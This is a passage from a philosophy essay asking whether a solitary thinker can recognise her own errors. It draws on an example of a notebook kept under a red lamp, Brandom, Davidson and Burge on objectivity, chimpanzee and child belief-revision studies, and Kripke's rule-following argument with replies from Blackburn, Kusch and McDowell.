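This ability doesn't amount to a grasp of error either. A cloth can look red from one place and white from another without anyone being wrong, because how it looks to someone doesn't commit her to a claim about its colour. Ann needs viewpoints to find out which of her judgements to give up, but she must already be making judgements and giving them up.

### One agent's record

Suppose Ben never comes in, and Ann keeps a notebook. She could keep the same record in her head, provided she remembers which claims she has taken back.

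| When | Entry | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday evening, under the lamp | 1. The swatch is red. | It looks red, and the light seems normal. |
| Tuesday morning, at the window | 2. The swatch is white. | It looks white in daylight. |
| Tuesday morning | 3. The swatch has not changed colour since Monday. | It spent the night in a closed drawer. |
| Tuesday morning | 4. Entries 1, 2 and 3 can't all be right. | Nothing is red all over and white all over at once. |
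| Tuesday morning | 5. Suppose the lamp is red. Then white cloth would look red under it, and so would white paper. | She is only supposing this. |
| Tuesday morning, under the lamp | 6. The lamp is red. | Paper that looked white at the window looks red here. |
| Tuesday morning | 7. Entry 1 withdrawn. I took the swatch to be red. It was white. | Entries 2, 3 and 6. |

At entry 4, Ann knows she has made a mistake but not which one. She could keep entry 1 by deciding that the cloth faded in the drawer, or that the window glass hides its colour. She can test her supposition about the lamp, because it predicts how a sheet of paper will look. Once the paper looks as predicted, she can explain why the cloth looked red on Monday without assuming that it was red. She can add that she had adequate reason for entry 1.

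Entry 7 contains both "I took the swatch to be red" and "It was white". In the first, Ann attributes a commitment to her Monday self, and in the second she acknowledges a commitment incompatible with it. This contrast appears when she keeps the old entry and marks it as wrong. Monday's entry and the one she made at the window don't contain it, since each is only about the cloth.

Keeping the old entry isn't enough without the mark. A thermometer that prints a reading every hour keeps all its old readings, but "19 degrees at noon" and "21 degrees at one" don't conflict, and neither corrects the other. If Ann had rubbed out entry 1 and written "white" in its place, she would be like the person in Davidson's example who comes to a new belief about the coin without noticing that the old one was wrong.

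Ann may still be mistaken on Tuesday, since "It was white" is only what she now believes. Ben could be mistaken in the same way when he corrects her, because he can only compare what she says with what he accepts. The possibility of error is therefore no reason to prefer his list to her notebook, but it does raise the question of why her judgement on Tuesday should count as a correction and not just as the latest thing that seems right to her.

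Brandom describes a very similar case in *Representation and the Experience of Error*, which interprets the introduction to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Someone sees a stick half under water and takes it to be bent. She pulls it out and takes it to be straight. All along she has believed that the stick is rigid and that taking it out of the water won't change its shape. She can't keep all these beliefs, so she gives up the belief that the stick was bent, perhaps because she trusts her eyes more when she isn't looking through both air and water.

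Brandom concludes from the example that she treats both beliefs as being about one stick when she treats "bent" and "straight" as incompatible, since one stick could be bent and another straight without conflict. He also concludes that when she gives up "bent" and keeps "straight", she treats the first belief as a mere appearance and the second as showing how the stick really is. She doesn't need the words "appearance" and "reality" to do this, because the distinction is implicit in how she repairs her beliefs. Elsewhere in his work on Hegel, Brandom writes that the experience of error teaches a thinker this distinction.

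The example seems to support Briscoe because it involves only one person, but Brandom would not accept that reading. He notes that Hegel's talk of "consciousness" in this part of the book leaves open whether Hegel means one individual, and that the later chapters make relations between individuals essential to understanding any one of them.

### Judging as keeping one's commitments together

The stick example rests on an account of judgement that Brandom finds in Kant. On this account, when we make a judgement we take on a responsibility to fit it into a whole with our other judgements. Kant calls this whole a "synthetic unity of apperception", which is roughly a body of judgements that one subject holds together and answers for.

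Brandom divides the work into three parts. Ann has to reject commitments that are incompatible with others she has made, as she does when she withdraws entry 1. She has to accept what follows from her commitments, for example that white curtains would match the swatch. And she has to be able to give reasons for her commitments. On this view, she is a judge because we can hold her responsible for doing any of this badly, which we can't do with an iron pipe that rusts in the rain.

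Although one agent can do all of this, Brandom thinks Kant's account needs supplementing because it takes the contents of judgements for granted. Ann has something to repair on Tuesday only because being red rules out being white. The account explains what she should do about incompatible claims, but not what makes them incompatible. In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom attributes to Hegel the complaint that Kant says almost nothing about where our ordinary concepts come from, and doesn't look hard enough at how they get definite contents.

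According to Brandom, Ann can't give her words their contents just by deciding what they rule out, for the reason given in his argument from recognition. He thinks the contents come from a language that other people already speak. He says it is up to me whether I claim that a coin is copper or silver. But if I say it is copper, I have committed myself to its melting at 1,084 °C and not at 1,083 °C, even if I have never heard of these figures. I have also ruled out its being an electrical insulator. Metallurgists could hold me to all this. Fitting judgements together, which Kant could describe for a single mind, therefore becomes a public activity. Brandom (2014), in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, says that Hegel no longer places it "principally between the ears of an individual".

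This is a more serious challenge to Briscoe than the claim that the idea of error has a use only among speakers. If "red" excluded "white" only because a community used the words that way, a lifelong hermit's notebook would contain no incompatible claims for her to find.

The coin example doesn't establish this, though. It shows that speakers can commit themselves to more than they know, but metallurgists can correct me because they have studied copper, which melted at the same temperature before anyone had measured it. Imagine a metallurgist who has always worked alone and uses her own word for the reddish metal in her crucible. She says that the lump in front of her is that metal and will stay solid at 1,090 °C. When it melts, she has to take something back, and she can tell this from the lump and her own earlier experiments with the metal. Brandom would fairly ask what makes her word stand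 for that metal and not for whatever she feels inclined to apply it to, but he can't answer for her by pointing to the experts who can correct our use of "copper".

### Are past selves other scorekeepers?

Brandom might reply that Monday's Ann, Tuesday's Ann and the Ann who supposes that the lamp is red are three scorekeepers who share a body, so her notebook only looks like the work of one agent.

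Brandom has left himself room to say this. In a 2010 remark quoted by Wanderer, he counts any situation as social, in his "I-thou" sense, if it contains both the perspective of acknowledging a commitment and the perspective of attributing one. Entry 7 contains both, so the notebook is already social by this standard. But "social" then no longer implies that anybody else is involved. A hermit would count as social too, and Briscoe could accept the thesis without changing his mind. The thesis conflicts with his view only if it requires the two perspectives to belong to different people.

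Brandom's own way of telling people apart suggests that Monday's Ann and Tuesday's Ann are one person. If I say that an animal is a fox, I may not also say that it is a rabbit, but you may. Brandom calls subjects units of account for commitments, and a single subject is whatever ought not to hold incompatible commitments at the same time. Ann's claim from Monday stays on her account until she withdraws it, so she has to deal with it on Tuesday. If Ben had written "red", she could have just disagreed with him. Wanderer similarly says that a person who notices a clash among her own commitments has to repair them, but a clash with someone else's needn't mean that she has done anything wrong. Ann can also withdraw entry 1, whereas only Ben could withdraw a claim he had made.

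The supposition is even less likely to count as a scorekeeper. When Ann supposes that the lamp is red, nobody has yet claimed that it is, so nobody is answerable for the claim.

Another reason not to treat Tuesday's Ann as one scorekeeper among several is that she undertakes a commitment herself, rather than only attributing commitments. Brandom mostly describes acknowledging a commitment as attributing it to oneself, but Wanderer points to a passage in *Making It Explicit* where Brandom denies that undertaking a commitment reduces to attributing it, even to oneself. Ann's notebook shows why he should deny it. If she had only two attributions, "red" to Monday's Ann and "white" to Tuesday's, she would know that the two disagreed but not which to believe. She writes "It was white" because of what she saw at the window, and that sentence is about the cloth, not about Tuesday's Ann.

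Monday's Ann also differs from Ben in that she can't answer back, which counts against the lone reasoner. Ben could say, "No, it's red, and your window is tinted," and Ann would have to respond. Wanderer argues that a practice of giving reasons must include such challenges. In a group whose members could ask for one another's reasons but never contradict one another, all criticism would happen in individual members' own thinking. People could change someone's mind only by getting her to accept claims that conflict with her beliefs and hoping she notices. Wanderer doubts that anything in such a group would count as a reason. He thinks we can trust what other people tell us without simply submitting to them because we could challenge them if we disagreed.

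This is a good account of what speakers need from one another. But a solitary person has nobody to submit to, so it doesn't show that she has no reasons. Wanderer also presents challenges between people as an extension of the noticing and repairing that each person does alone. If that is right, it is hard to see how the repairs in Ann's notebook could depend on the challenges.

### Learning the skill from other people

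Ann presumably learned to keep track of her mistakes from people who pointed them out to her. Somebody taught her the word "red", and somebody may have taught her not to trust colours under coloured lamps. Her notebook may therefore seem to be, indirectly, other people's work.

Briscoe can grant that Ann learned the skill from others, because that is a causal claim. The philosopher John McDowell, whom Briscoe quotes, holds that nobody could acquire the capacities of a rational animal without being brought into a social practice. But he thinks that someone who has them can become entitled to claims "by her own efforts". People learn long division from teachers too, but the teacher isn't what makes their answers correct. If a second Ann came into existence with the same abilities but no childhood, she could fill in the same notebook, and it isn't obvious what her entries would lack.

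Someone who sides with Brandom can say that they would lack a history, and that history sometimes matters to what a thing is. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because it didn't come from the mint. But origin matters for banknotes because a bank has promised to honour only the ones it issued. For the comparison to work, we would need a similar explanation of why a person's past conversations matter to whether "It was white" can be a claim about the cloth. Everyone who makes such claims learned to do so from other people, but that doesn't explain why those conversations matter.

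## The case that perception is objective before any reasoning

Davidson, Brandom and Briscoe all ask what makes Ann's judgements answerable to the cloth. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that objectivity begins earlier, in perception, which can represent or misrepresent the world before anyone judges or says anything. On his view, Ann misperceived the white swatch as red before she formed an opinion about it, and a monkey in her place could have done the same.

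Burge argues against a view he calls Individual Representationalism. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, a reply to him, describes it as the claim that a creature can represent things objectively only if it also represents the conditions that make this possible. Davidson's premise that thought requires the concept of objectivity is one example. Burge thinks such views require far too much of a perceiver. By analogy, digesting bread depends on enzymes, but a person can digest it without knowing about them.

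### Seeing one colour in different lights

The light that reaches Ann's eye from the swatch depends on both the cloth and the lamp. We can divide light into long, middle and short wavelengths, which look roughly red, green and blue. Suppose daylight has a strength of 100 in each, and the red lamp has strengths of 100, 10 and 10. Suppose white cloth reflects 90 per cent of all three, and red cloth reflects 90 per cent of the long wavelengths and 9 per cent of the others.

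| What Ann looks at | Long | Middle | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cloth in daylight | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Red cloth in daylight | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| White cloth under the red lamp | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The last two rows are the same, so the light from the cloth alone doesn't determine which cloth Ann is looking at. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. It also arises for size, since a small thing nearby and a large thing far away can cast the same image on the eye.

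In ordinary conditions there is more to go on. Put the white cloth in front of a grey wall that reflects 50 per cent of everything, and light both with a yellowish bulb that gives out 100, 70 and 40. The cloth now sends 90, 63 and 36 to the eye, which is very different from what it sends in daylight. But the wall sends 50, 35 and 20, so the cloth is still 1.8 times as bright as the wall at every wavelength, just as it is in daylight. A visual system that responds to such ratios can represent the cloth as white in both lights. (Actual vision also uses other cues, and this one can mislead if the wall is coloured.)

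Psychologists call this ability colour constancy. We also have constancies for shape and size, so a plate looks round from an angle and a friend doesn't seem to shrink as she walks away. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that having these constancies is enough for perception, and conjectures that nothing can perceive without them.

The processing is automatic and unconscious, so Ann doesn't work out any ratios. Burge holds that even her visual system doesn't represent the principles it follows, just as the planets don't represent Kepler's laws. But the resulting perception belongs to Ann and guides what she does, for instance when she reaches for the white cloth in a pile.

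The same processing makes Ann see the white cloth as red when it is under the red lamp and she has nothing helpful to compare it with. Her perception is inaccurate because the cloth is white, and it would still be inaccurate if every creature with eyes saw the cloth as red. It therefore has objective content, although Ann has used neither language nor the concept of objectivity. Burge also thinks that vision works largely independently of belief. When Ben tells Ann about the lamp, she withdraws her claim, but the cloth may still look red to her.

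Colour is a slightly awkward example because how brown or black a patch looks depends partly on its surroundings, and some philosophers doubt that colour vision tracks a property of surfaces. But Burge can make the same argument with size and shape.

### Tracking a colour and answering to reasons

A defender of Brandom can accept all the vision science and still deny that the monkey represents anything objectively. A thermometer tracks temperature and Brandom's parrot tracks red things, but neither has undertaken a commitment. The monkey's vision tracks colour through more complicated changes in the light, but the monkey can't give a reason for seeing the fruit as ripe. On this view, its perception is inaccurate only by a standard that people apply to it, just as a stopped clock is wrong only by the standard of the people who use clocks.

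Burge agrees that tracking is not enough. An amoeba responds to light, and we could call its response accurate or inaccurate, but that would not help explain what the amoeba does. He thinks colour constancy is different. To explain why the cloth looks white by the bulb and red under the lamp, a vision scientist has to say what colour Ann sees it as having and how the same process can get that right in one case and wrong in the other. Burge discusses this argument in an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), where he says that the notion of representational content is justified in science by its role in successful explanations.

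A second way to deflate perceptual error is to reduce it to biological failure. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan have defended accounts of this kind, on which, roughly, a state misrepresents when it fails to do what it evolved to do. Burge replies that either can occur without the other. Of perceptual states he says, "Their representational job is to get something right, not to get something done." Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when no predator is near, and running away makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms may help it survive even though they misrepresent its surroundings.

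This reply doesn't yet meet Brandom's demand for reasons. To meet it, Burge has to distinguish being right or wrong from being able to defend oneself. That distinction seems correct, because Ann's perception under the lamp is inaccurate even though she couldn't be asked to justify how the cloth looks to her. So Burge has a strong case that perception has objective content.

But Burge's argument leaves room for a narrower version of Brandom's thesis, because Burge says that perceptions are not propositional. A perception picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, somewhat like pointing at the swatch and thinking "red". Ann can deny, suppose or draw inferences from the claim that the swatch is red, but she can't do any of this with her perception of the swatch until she has turned it into a judgement. Brandom could therefore concede that monkeys perceive the colour of fruit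 and still hold that only speakers make claims about it.

Davidson's position is harder to soften, because he says that thought has no content without two creatures responding to the same things. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Burge makes Davidson sound sillier than he is. Burge takes him to say that nobody could see a table without first being interpreted by another speaker, whereas Davidson described triangulation as a "prelinguistic, precognitive situation". On the reviewer's reading, Davidson thinks perceptual content and language arise together. That view is more sensible, but it still implies that a monkey doesn't see fruit as ripe, and it doesn't help vision science explain what the monkey does.

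The same reviewer also questions where Burge separates tracking from perceiving. Salmon find their home stream partly by smell after crossing thousands of miles of ocean. Burge denies that they perceive the stream, because as far as anyone knows their sense of smell doesn't determine both the direction and the distance of anything. The reviewer objects that salmon recognise the stream's odour in constantly changing mixtures, which seems to be another kind of constancy. If so, Burge has put the boundary in the wrong place, but moving it would not help Davidson, because more animals would then count as perceivers.

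### From perceiving to believing

Nicholas Griffin takes up the narrower thesis in *Brandom and the brutes* (*Synthese*, 2018). He likes Brandom's idea that a propositional content is whatever can serve as a premise or a conclusion, but sees no good reason to add that only language users can have states with such contents. Griffin agrees with Brandom that the practice of giving and asking for reasons is enough to confer propositional content, but denies that it is required. He says that Brandom sometimes acknowledges this gap but does nothing to close it.

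Griffin also suspects that Brandom confuses what we need to attribute a belief with what a creature needs to have one. I can't report a dog's belief about a rabbit without using language, but it doesn't follow that the dog needs language to have the belief. The comparison of the monkey with a stopped clock invites the same objection, since the fact that we describe the monkey's perception as inaccurate doesn't show that our description makes it inaccurate.

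According to Griffin, grasping an inference is a practical skill that one can have without being able to state the inference. A dog that follows a scent to a burrow may have enough of this skill to believe that the rabbit is inside. The dog can't reason with "all" and "some", or turn "if it's a rabbit, it has fur" into "if it has no fur, it isn't a rabbit". Griffin grants that this may put some beliefs about rabbits out of its reach. But he says that if every belief about a rabbit's location required such abilities, many humans would struggle to have one.

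Griffin finds a possible case of scorekeeping among bees. In a study by James Gould, bees trained to feed on a platform in the middle of a lake returned and danced to show where the food was, but no other bees went. When the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, the dancers recruited plenty of bees. The bees in the hive may have registered the claim that there was food in the lake without accepting it, or they may just have been less ready to fly to places over water. Griffin says his argument doesn't depend on the first explanation, and he admits he doesn't know how much of Brandom's scorekeeping would remain without language.

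Griffin gives us grounds to reject one argument against animal belief, but we still need evidence that animals reason. The best evidence would come from cases where new information invalidates an old reason.

### Chimpanzees and undercut evidence

Ann might lose her entitlement to "It's red" in two ways. What she sees when she looks at the swatch by the window supports a different belief, while Ben's news about the lamp only takes away her reason for the old one. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, call the first kind of evidence an overriding defeater and the second an undermining defeater. They think one can respond to an overriding defeater without thinking about evidence, because a toddler who finds a box empty can just stop believing that the toy is in it. But to respond to at least some undermining defeaters, one has to identify one's evidence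 and judge it misleading.

In 2025, the psychologist Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested how chimpanzees respond to strong and weak clues. ScienceAlert describes five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, where the animals looked for food in boxes. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives figures for what appear to be three of the experiments. In two of them, 15 chimpanzees chose a box based on one clue, received a clue that favoured the other box, and chose again. They switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first (p < .001 in both, meaning that if the order of the clues didn't matter, a difference at least that large would arise less than once in a thousand times).

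The test of undermining evidence involved 22 chimpanzees. In the version with sound, a chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which would explain the noise, or a leaf, which wouldn't. In the visual version, the animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then showed it either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a fully transparent screen. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (p < .001), and the effect was similar for sight and hearing. The leaf control rules out the possibility that the animals give up on a box whenever something inedible turns up.

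In 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, describes the chimpanzee as reasoning that it believed the food was there because of the noise, but that the stone defeats this evidence, so it has to give up the belief. Davidson could offer a simpler description, on which the chimpanzee thinks about the stone and the box but never about its own reasons. It learns that a stone made the noise and no longer expects food, just as someone might stop expecting a coin in her pocket without thinking about her earlier belief.

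Even on the simpler description, the chimpanzee connects the stone with a noise it heard earlier and changes its choice accordingly, which is hard to do without some record of what the choice was based on. Griffin would probably count that as inference. Christopher Krupenye, a researcher not involved in the study, sees signs of reflection, but he says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that it is unclear how an animal without language could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs, and that the chimpanzees may think mostly in pictures.

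The result bears on the constitutive reading, but only on its claim about language. If the chimpanzees were correcting beliefs, then creatures that can't give or ask for reasons in words can have beliefs that are correct or incorrect depending on the facts. Defenders of Davidson and Brandom will deny that the chimpanzees were correcting beliefs. The experiments also don't show what a solitary animal could do, because chimpanzees live in groups and interact constantly.

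### When the evidence conflicts

O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, came closer to testing whether an animal can treat its own belief as possibly mistaken. They showed 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds two boxes with windows, one containing a bigger reward than the other. After a participant chose a box, the experimenter turned both boxes to show a second view. In some trials, hidden lenses made the smaller reward look bigger in this view. The participant could then choose again immediately or first peek in from the top.

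The apes and the five-year-olds peeked more often when the two views conflicted, but the three-year-olds did not. When the new view contradicted their earlier belief, participants who peeked were also more likely to look first in the box that belief favoured. O'Madagain and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if the participants were thinking only of the latest evidence. Their behaviour resembles Ann's when she writes that her entries can't all be right, before she knows which one to withdraw.

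A less generous explanation is that conflicting views make an animal hesitate, and it has learned to look for more information whenever it hesitates. The researchers reply that the apes searched in exactly the right place. But the warm-up trials had given the apes practice at peeking into the boxes, and the researchers excluded those that didn't peek, so it isn't surprising that the rest peeked there later. The order in which they looked is better evidence, but it doesn't settle whether an ape thinks "I might be wrong" or is just drawn back to the box it liked before.

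In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees pick one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. This shows some sensitivity to uncertainty, but an animal could prefer a safe reward to a gamble without thinking about its own guess.

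In their second study, O'Madagain and colleagues tested 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds with a partner who disagreed with them, instead of a conflicting view. Each participant saw food go into one box, then watched a partner look inside and choose the other, because a hidden trick had made the food appear there. Children of both ages peeked more often after the disagreement, while the apes mostly ignored it. When they had no information of their own, the apes followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, which was above chance, compared with 88 per cent for three-year-olds. The apes may therefore have responded less to disagreement partly because they trusted their partners less to begin with.

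Davidson thinks that other people's conflicting views give us a use for the concept of error. If this were also how every species comes to check its beliefs, disagreement should prompt checking at least as early as conflicting evidence does. Three-year-olds fit this prediction, but apes don't. This bears on the causal reading and suggests that there is more than one way to come to check one's beliefs. It doesn't refute the constitutive reading, because Davidson can say that the apes' checking involves no concept of error.

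The chimpanzee abstract also reports a social experiment, in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it (p = .043). This result is much weaker than the others but compatible with the second study, where the apes always had their own evidence. Nobody asked for a reason in either experiment. Schleihauf herself suggests in Scientific American that humans may differ here, in that "we give and ask for reasons."

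### Toddlers and late learners of language

Children can revise beliefs long before they can defend them. Melis and Blakey note that children struggle to explain their reasons until they are about five or six. They argue that the ability to defend beliefs grows out of the ability to revise them, so a child who has repeatedly had to correct a belief might come to treat its source as unreliable without first learning to answer requests for reasons.

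In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tested whether two-year-olds, dogs and pigs would be less willing to follow a person who had proved unreliable. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, and another did so only half the time. Later, both people pointed out a screen with a new action. Neither the children nor the animals responded selectively, which is disappointing for the proposed route, at least at age two. But the task also required subjects to remember two people's records and apply them to a new kind of signal, so the result doesn't show that conversation has to supply what is missing.

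Psychologists have more evidence about how language affects children's understanding of other people's mistakes. In a typical false-belief test, someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the child has to say or show where the first person will look. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign often learn language years late. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which such children were also late to pass false-belief tests. They were late even when the tests used as few words as possible, so the delay is probably not just a failure to understand the instructions. The children's vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "She thinks that the toy is in the box" both predicted how well they did.

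Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who use homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops without access to a conventional sign language. They conclude that watching other people interact does not produce false-belief understanding without linguistic input. This suggests that language contributes something that observing social interaction does not, which Davidson and Brandom can welcome. But this is a causal finding about how humans acquire an ability, so Burge and Briscoe can accept it too.

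The effect of language may also be less simple than these studies suggest. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study in which hearing participants did better than deaf young adults on harder tasks, such as working out what one person believes about another's belief. Among the deaf participants, neither skill in sign language nor the age at which they had learned it predicted scores, and the few native signers did no better than the rest. The review also gives reasons to distrust the gap between hearing and deaf participants, since the analysis included people who had failed the control questions, and the test was probably written, which may have put deaf participants at a disadvantage.

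These findings don't easily support Davidson's whole argument. Davidson holds that thought requires the concept of objective truth. If failing a false-belief test shows that a person lacks this concept, then the homesigners who fail have no beliefs at all, not even about where they live, which is very hard to accept. Davidson would do better to say that the test measures something narrower, such as skill at predicting what a mistaken person will do, and that someone can fail it and still know that beliefs can be false. But then the evidence that language helps people pass the test is not evidence that they need language to have the concept.

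## Whether a lone thinker can be wrong by its own standard

Ann can correct her notebook only if she has a standard that her entries can fail to meet. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could have such a standard alone. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone who writes a sign in a diary each time a certain sensation comes back. The diarist can check whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's only by whether it seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and so we can't talk about "right" here (quoted in McDowell's 1984 paper *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*).

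The diarist's language is private in a strong sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* summarises the argument, nobody else could understand such a language even in principle, and its inventor couldn't either, because he couldn't give its signs meanings. Ann's notebook is different, since anyone could look at the cloth and work out what she means by "white". Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, calls a language solitary if only one person uses it but others could share it.

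The cloth gives Ann a check that the diarist lacks, but only if she uses "white" on Tuesday as she did on Monday. If her use is the same only because it seems the same to her, Wittgenstein's worry still applies. McDowell explains that this threatens objectivity because, to think that things are a certain way whether or not anyone looks, we have to think that a word's meaning settles how it applies to cases nobody has judged. Otherwise there is no sense in which the burnt swatch, which nobody ever called white, was white all along.

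### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned the worry into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him and did not endorse it, so philosophers credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the main example, which is about addition.

Suppose Ann has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He claims that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which he defines like this:

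- If both numbers are smaller than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

| Question | Answer if "plus" means plus | Answer if "plus" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 "plus" 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 "plus" 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 "plus" 57 | 125 | 5 |

All the sums Ann has ever done are like the top two rows, so her record fits both meanings. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that Ann remembers everything she ever did or thought, but he wants to know which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

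Ann might reply that she always took the answer to be larger than either number, without exception. But the sceptic can say that she meant something odd by "exception" too, and by any other word she uses to explain herself.

She does better to point to her dispositions, meaning what she would have said if asked. Yesterday she would have answered 125. Kripke has three objections to this. First, some numbers are so long that Ann could never take them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will add 8 and 7, write down 5, add 6 and 5, and end up with 115. If her dispositions settle what she means, she has correctly worked out some function other than addition, and 115 isn't a mistake. Third, even a complete list of the answers she would give doesn't include which answers she *should* give.

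Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about Ann settles what she meant, and the argument works just as well for "red" as for "plus". His alternative account of talk about meaning is that we may say Ann means plus if we have seen her answers agree with ours in enough cases. This is a condition for a community to accept her as someone who adds, and it doesn't apply to a person we consider entirely on her own.

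### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, argues that a community is no better off than Ann. He begins by defending dispositions against two of Kripke's objections. A brittle glass would break if it hit a rock near Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the answer Ann would accept for an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating the steps she uses for small sums, although she won't live long enough to repeat them. As for mistakes, she is disposed to answer 115, but also to replace it with 125 when she checks.

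Blackburn also doubts that someone could follow a twisted rule without showing any sign of it before the odd case came up. He imagines a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean "two at a time up to 1,000, and then four", he may object straight away, because he can't carry four bricks. But Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't explain what being faithful to a rule is. They can only help us identify the rule.

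He then argues that the community, too, has done only finitely many sums, and that some numbers are too big for any of its members to add. So if Ann's record fits a twisted rule, the community's record does too. Its members may even have learned different twisted rules and agreed so far by luck.

Agreement doesn't make a judgement right, though the community might answer that its agreement is the standard. If everyone suddenly said that 57 and 68 make 5, Ann would still be right to say 125, just as the crowd under the red lamp doesn't make the swatch red. Judgements differ in this way from notes in an orchestra without a score, which is Blackburn's comparison for the community's answer. In that orchestra, a player who hits C sharp while the others play a C major chord is wrong because she is out of harmony with them.

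The only reply left to the community is that its members simply treat one another as following the same rule, and that no deeper fact is needed. Blackburn allows this, but Ann can treat her earlier selves the same way, because her Monday and Tuesday selves are related as two members of a community are. The sceptical argument therefore works against both the individual and the community, or against neither.

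This would be empty self-congratulation if nothing depended on whether Ann was right. Wittgenstein's diarist writes down his sign and does nothing with it. Blackburn suggests giving him a project, such as predicting when the sensation will return so that he can have more pleasant sensations. His predictions will sometimes fail, and he will soon find it ridiculous to think that whatever seems right to him is right.

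### Where the symmetry might fail

Kusch thinks that anyone who says a community is no better off than an isolated person is treating the community as one large person. He quotes Donna Summerfield, who grants that a whole community may be unable to tell what seems right to it from what is right. But she says each member can tell the two apart, whereas an isolated person can't.

Each member can still notice that her responses differ from the others'. McDowell calls this at best a thin surrogate for right and wrong. Someone who said "white" in the room with the red lamp would differ from the others and be correct. Summerfield has described how what Ann takes to be so can differ from what other people do, but objective content requires that it can differ from what is so.

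Kusch thinks Blackburn's comparison of earlier selves to members of a community makes the opposite mistake, by treating one person as a small group. He quotes a better objection than Summerfield's, from Michael Esfeld, which is that two people can disagree at the same time about the same thing and put pressure on each other until they converge. Ann's past self can't reply, so her present self always has the advantage. Kusch adds that his family can browbeat him or surprise him with an argument, but he has no idea how to browbeat his past self.

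This is a real difference, but it is hard to see how it could give Ann a standard she would otherwise lack. A person can lose an argument and still be right. Ann's present self also keeps its special position when Ben objects, because she still has to judge what he means and whether he has a point.

In *Communalism, Correction and Nihilistic Solitary Rule-Following Arguments*, Knorpp (2015) considers whether correction by other people could make rule-following possible when self-correction could not. He concludes that arguments for this are "extremely unlikely to succeed". He tests them on a pair of people. He thinks this is generous to the community view, because a single critic reacts as a community in perfect agreement would, and the disagreements in real communities raise further problems. On Knorpp's reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein holds that nobody follows rules, not even communities,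 and offers communities a useful substitute.

### McDowell's way out

McDowell thinks this debate starts from a choice between two bad options. The first is that understanding a word means putting an interpretation on it. Any interpretation can itself be taken in several ways, so it needs another interpretation behind it, and the sceptic can repeat this objection forever. The second is that, at bottom, there are only people who make similar noises in similar situations. But then nothing makes any of the noises correct. McDowell agrees with Blackburn that if one person's noises don't amount to meaning, it is unclear how several people's matching noises could.

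McDowell argues instead that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it. Someone who has learned to use signposts sees one and turns left, without first deciding what the arrow means. She is still following the signpost, rather than just moving, because there is a custom of using signposts. McDowell doesn't think the custom makes agreement the test of truth. A community that calls something yellow is wrong if the thing isn't yellow, even if all its members agree.

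McDowell warns that anyone who thinks the custom could plausibly belong to just one person may be imagining a private interpretation without realising it. He also argues that a community is necessary. In his view, people who share a language can hear what others mean in their words without having to work it out, and meaning is possible only because they can do this.

That account of conversation is attractive, but someone alone has nobody else's meaning to hear. She needs to follow her own signs without interpreting them. If she has notched trees to mark a path, she can turn at a notch as unthinkingly as we turn at a signpost. McDowell shows how a shared custom could avoid both bad options, but he doesn't show that a solitary custom couldn't.

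### Three people alone on islands

Ann grew up among speakers, so she is a poor test of the community view. According to Kusch, the most common version of that view requires only that a rule-follower has belonged to a group at some time. Kusch defends a stronger version, which says the rule-follower must currently belong to a group whose other members follow the same rule. The philosopher Colin McGinn objects that if the rest of humanity died while you slept, you could surely still follow rules when you woke up. Kusch replies that this merely restates the view he rejects. Even so, his view implies that you couldn't, and many people will count that against it.

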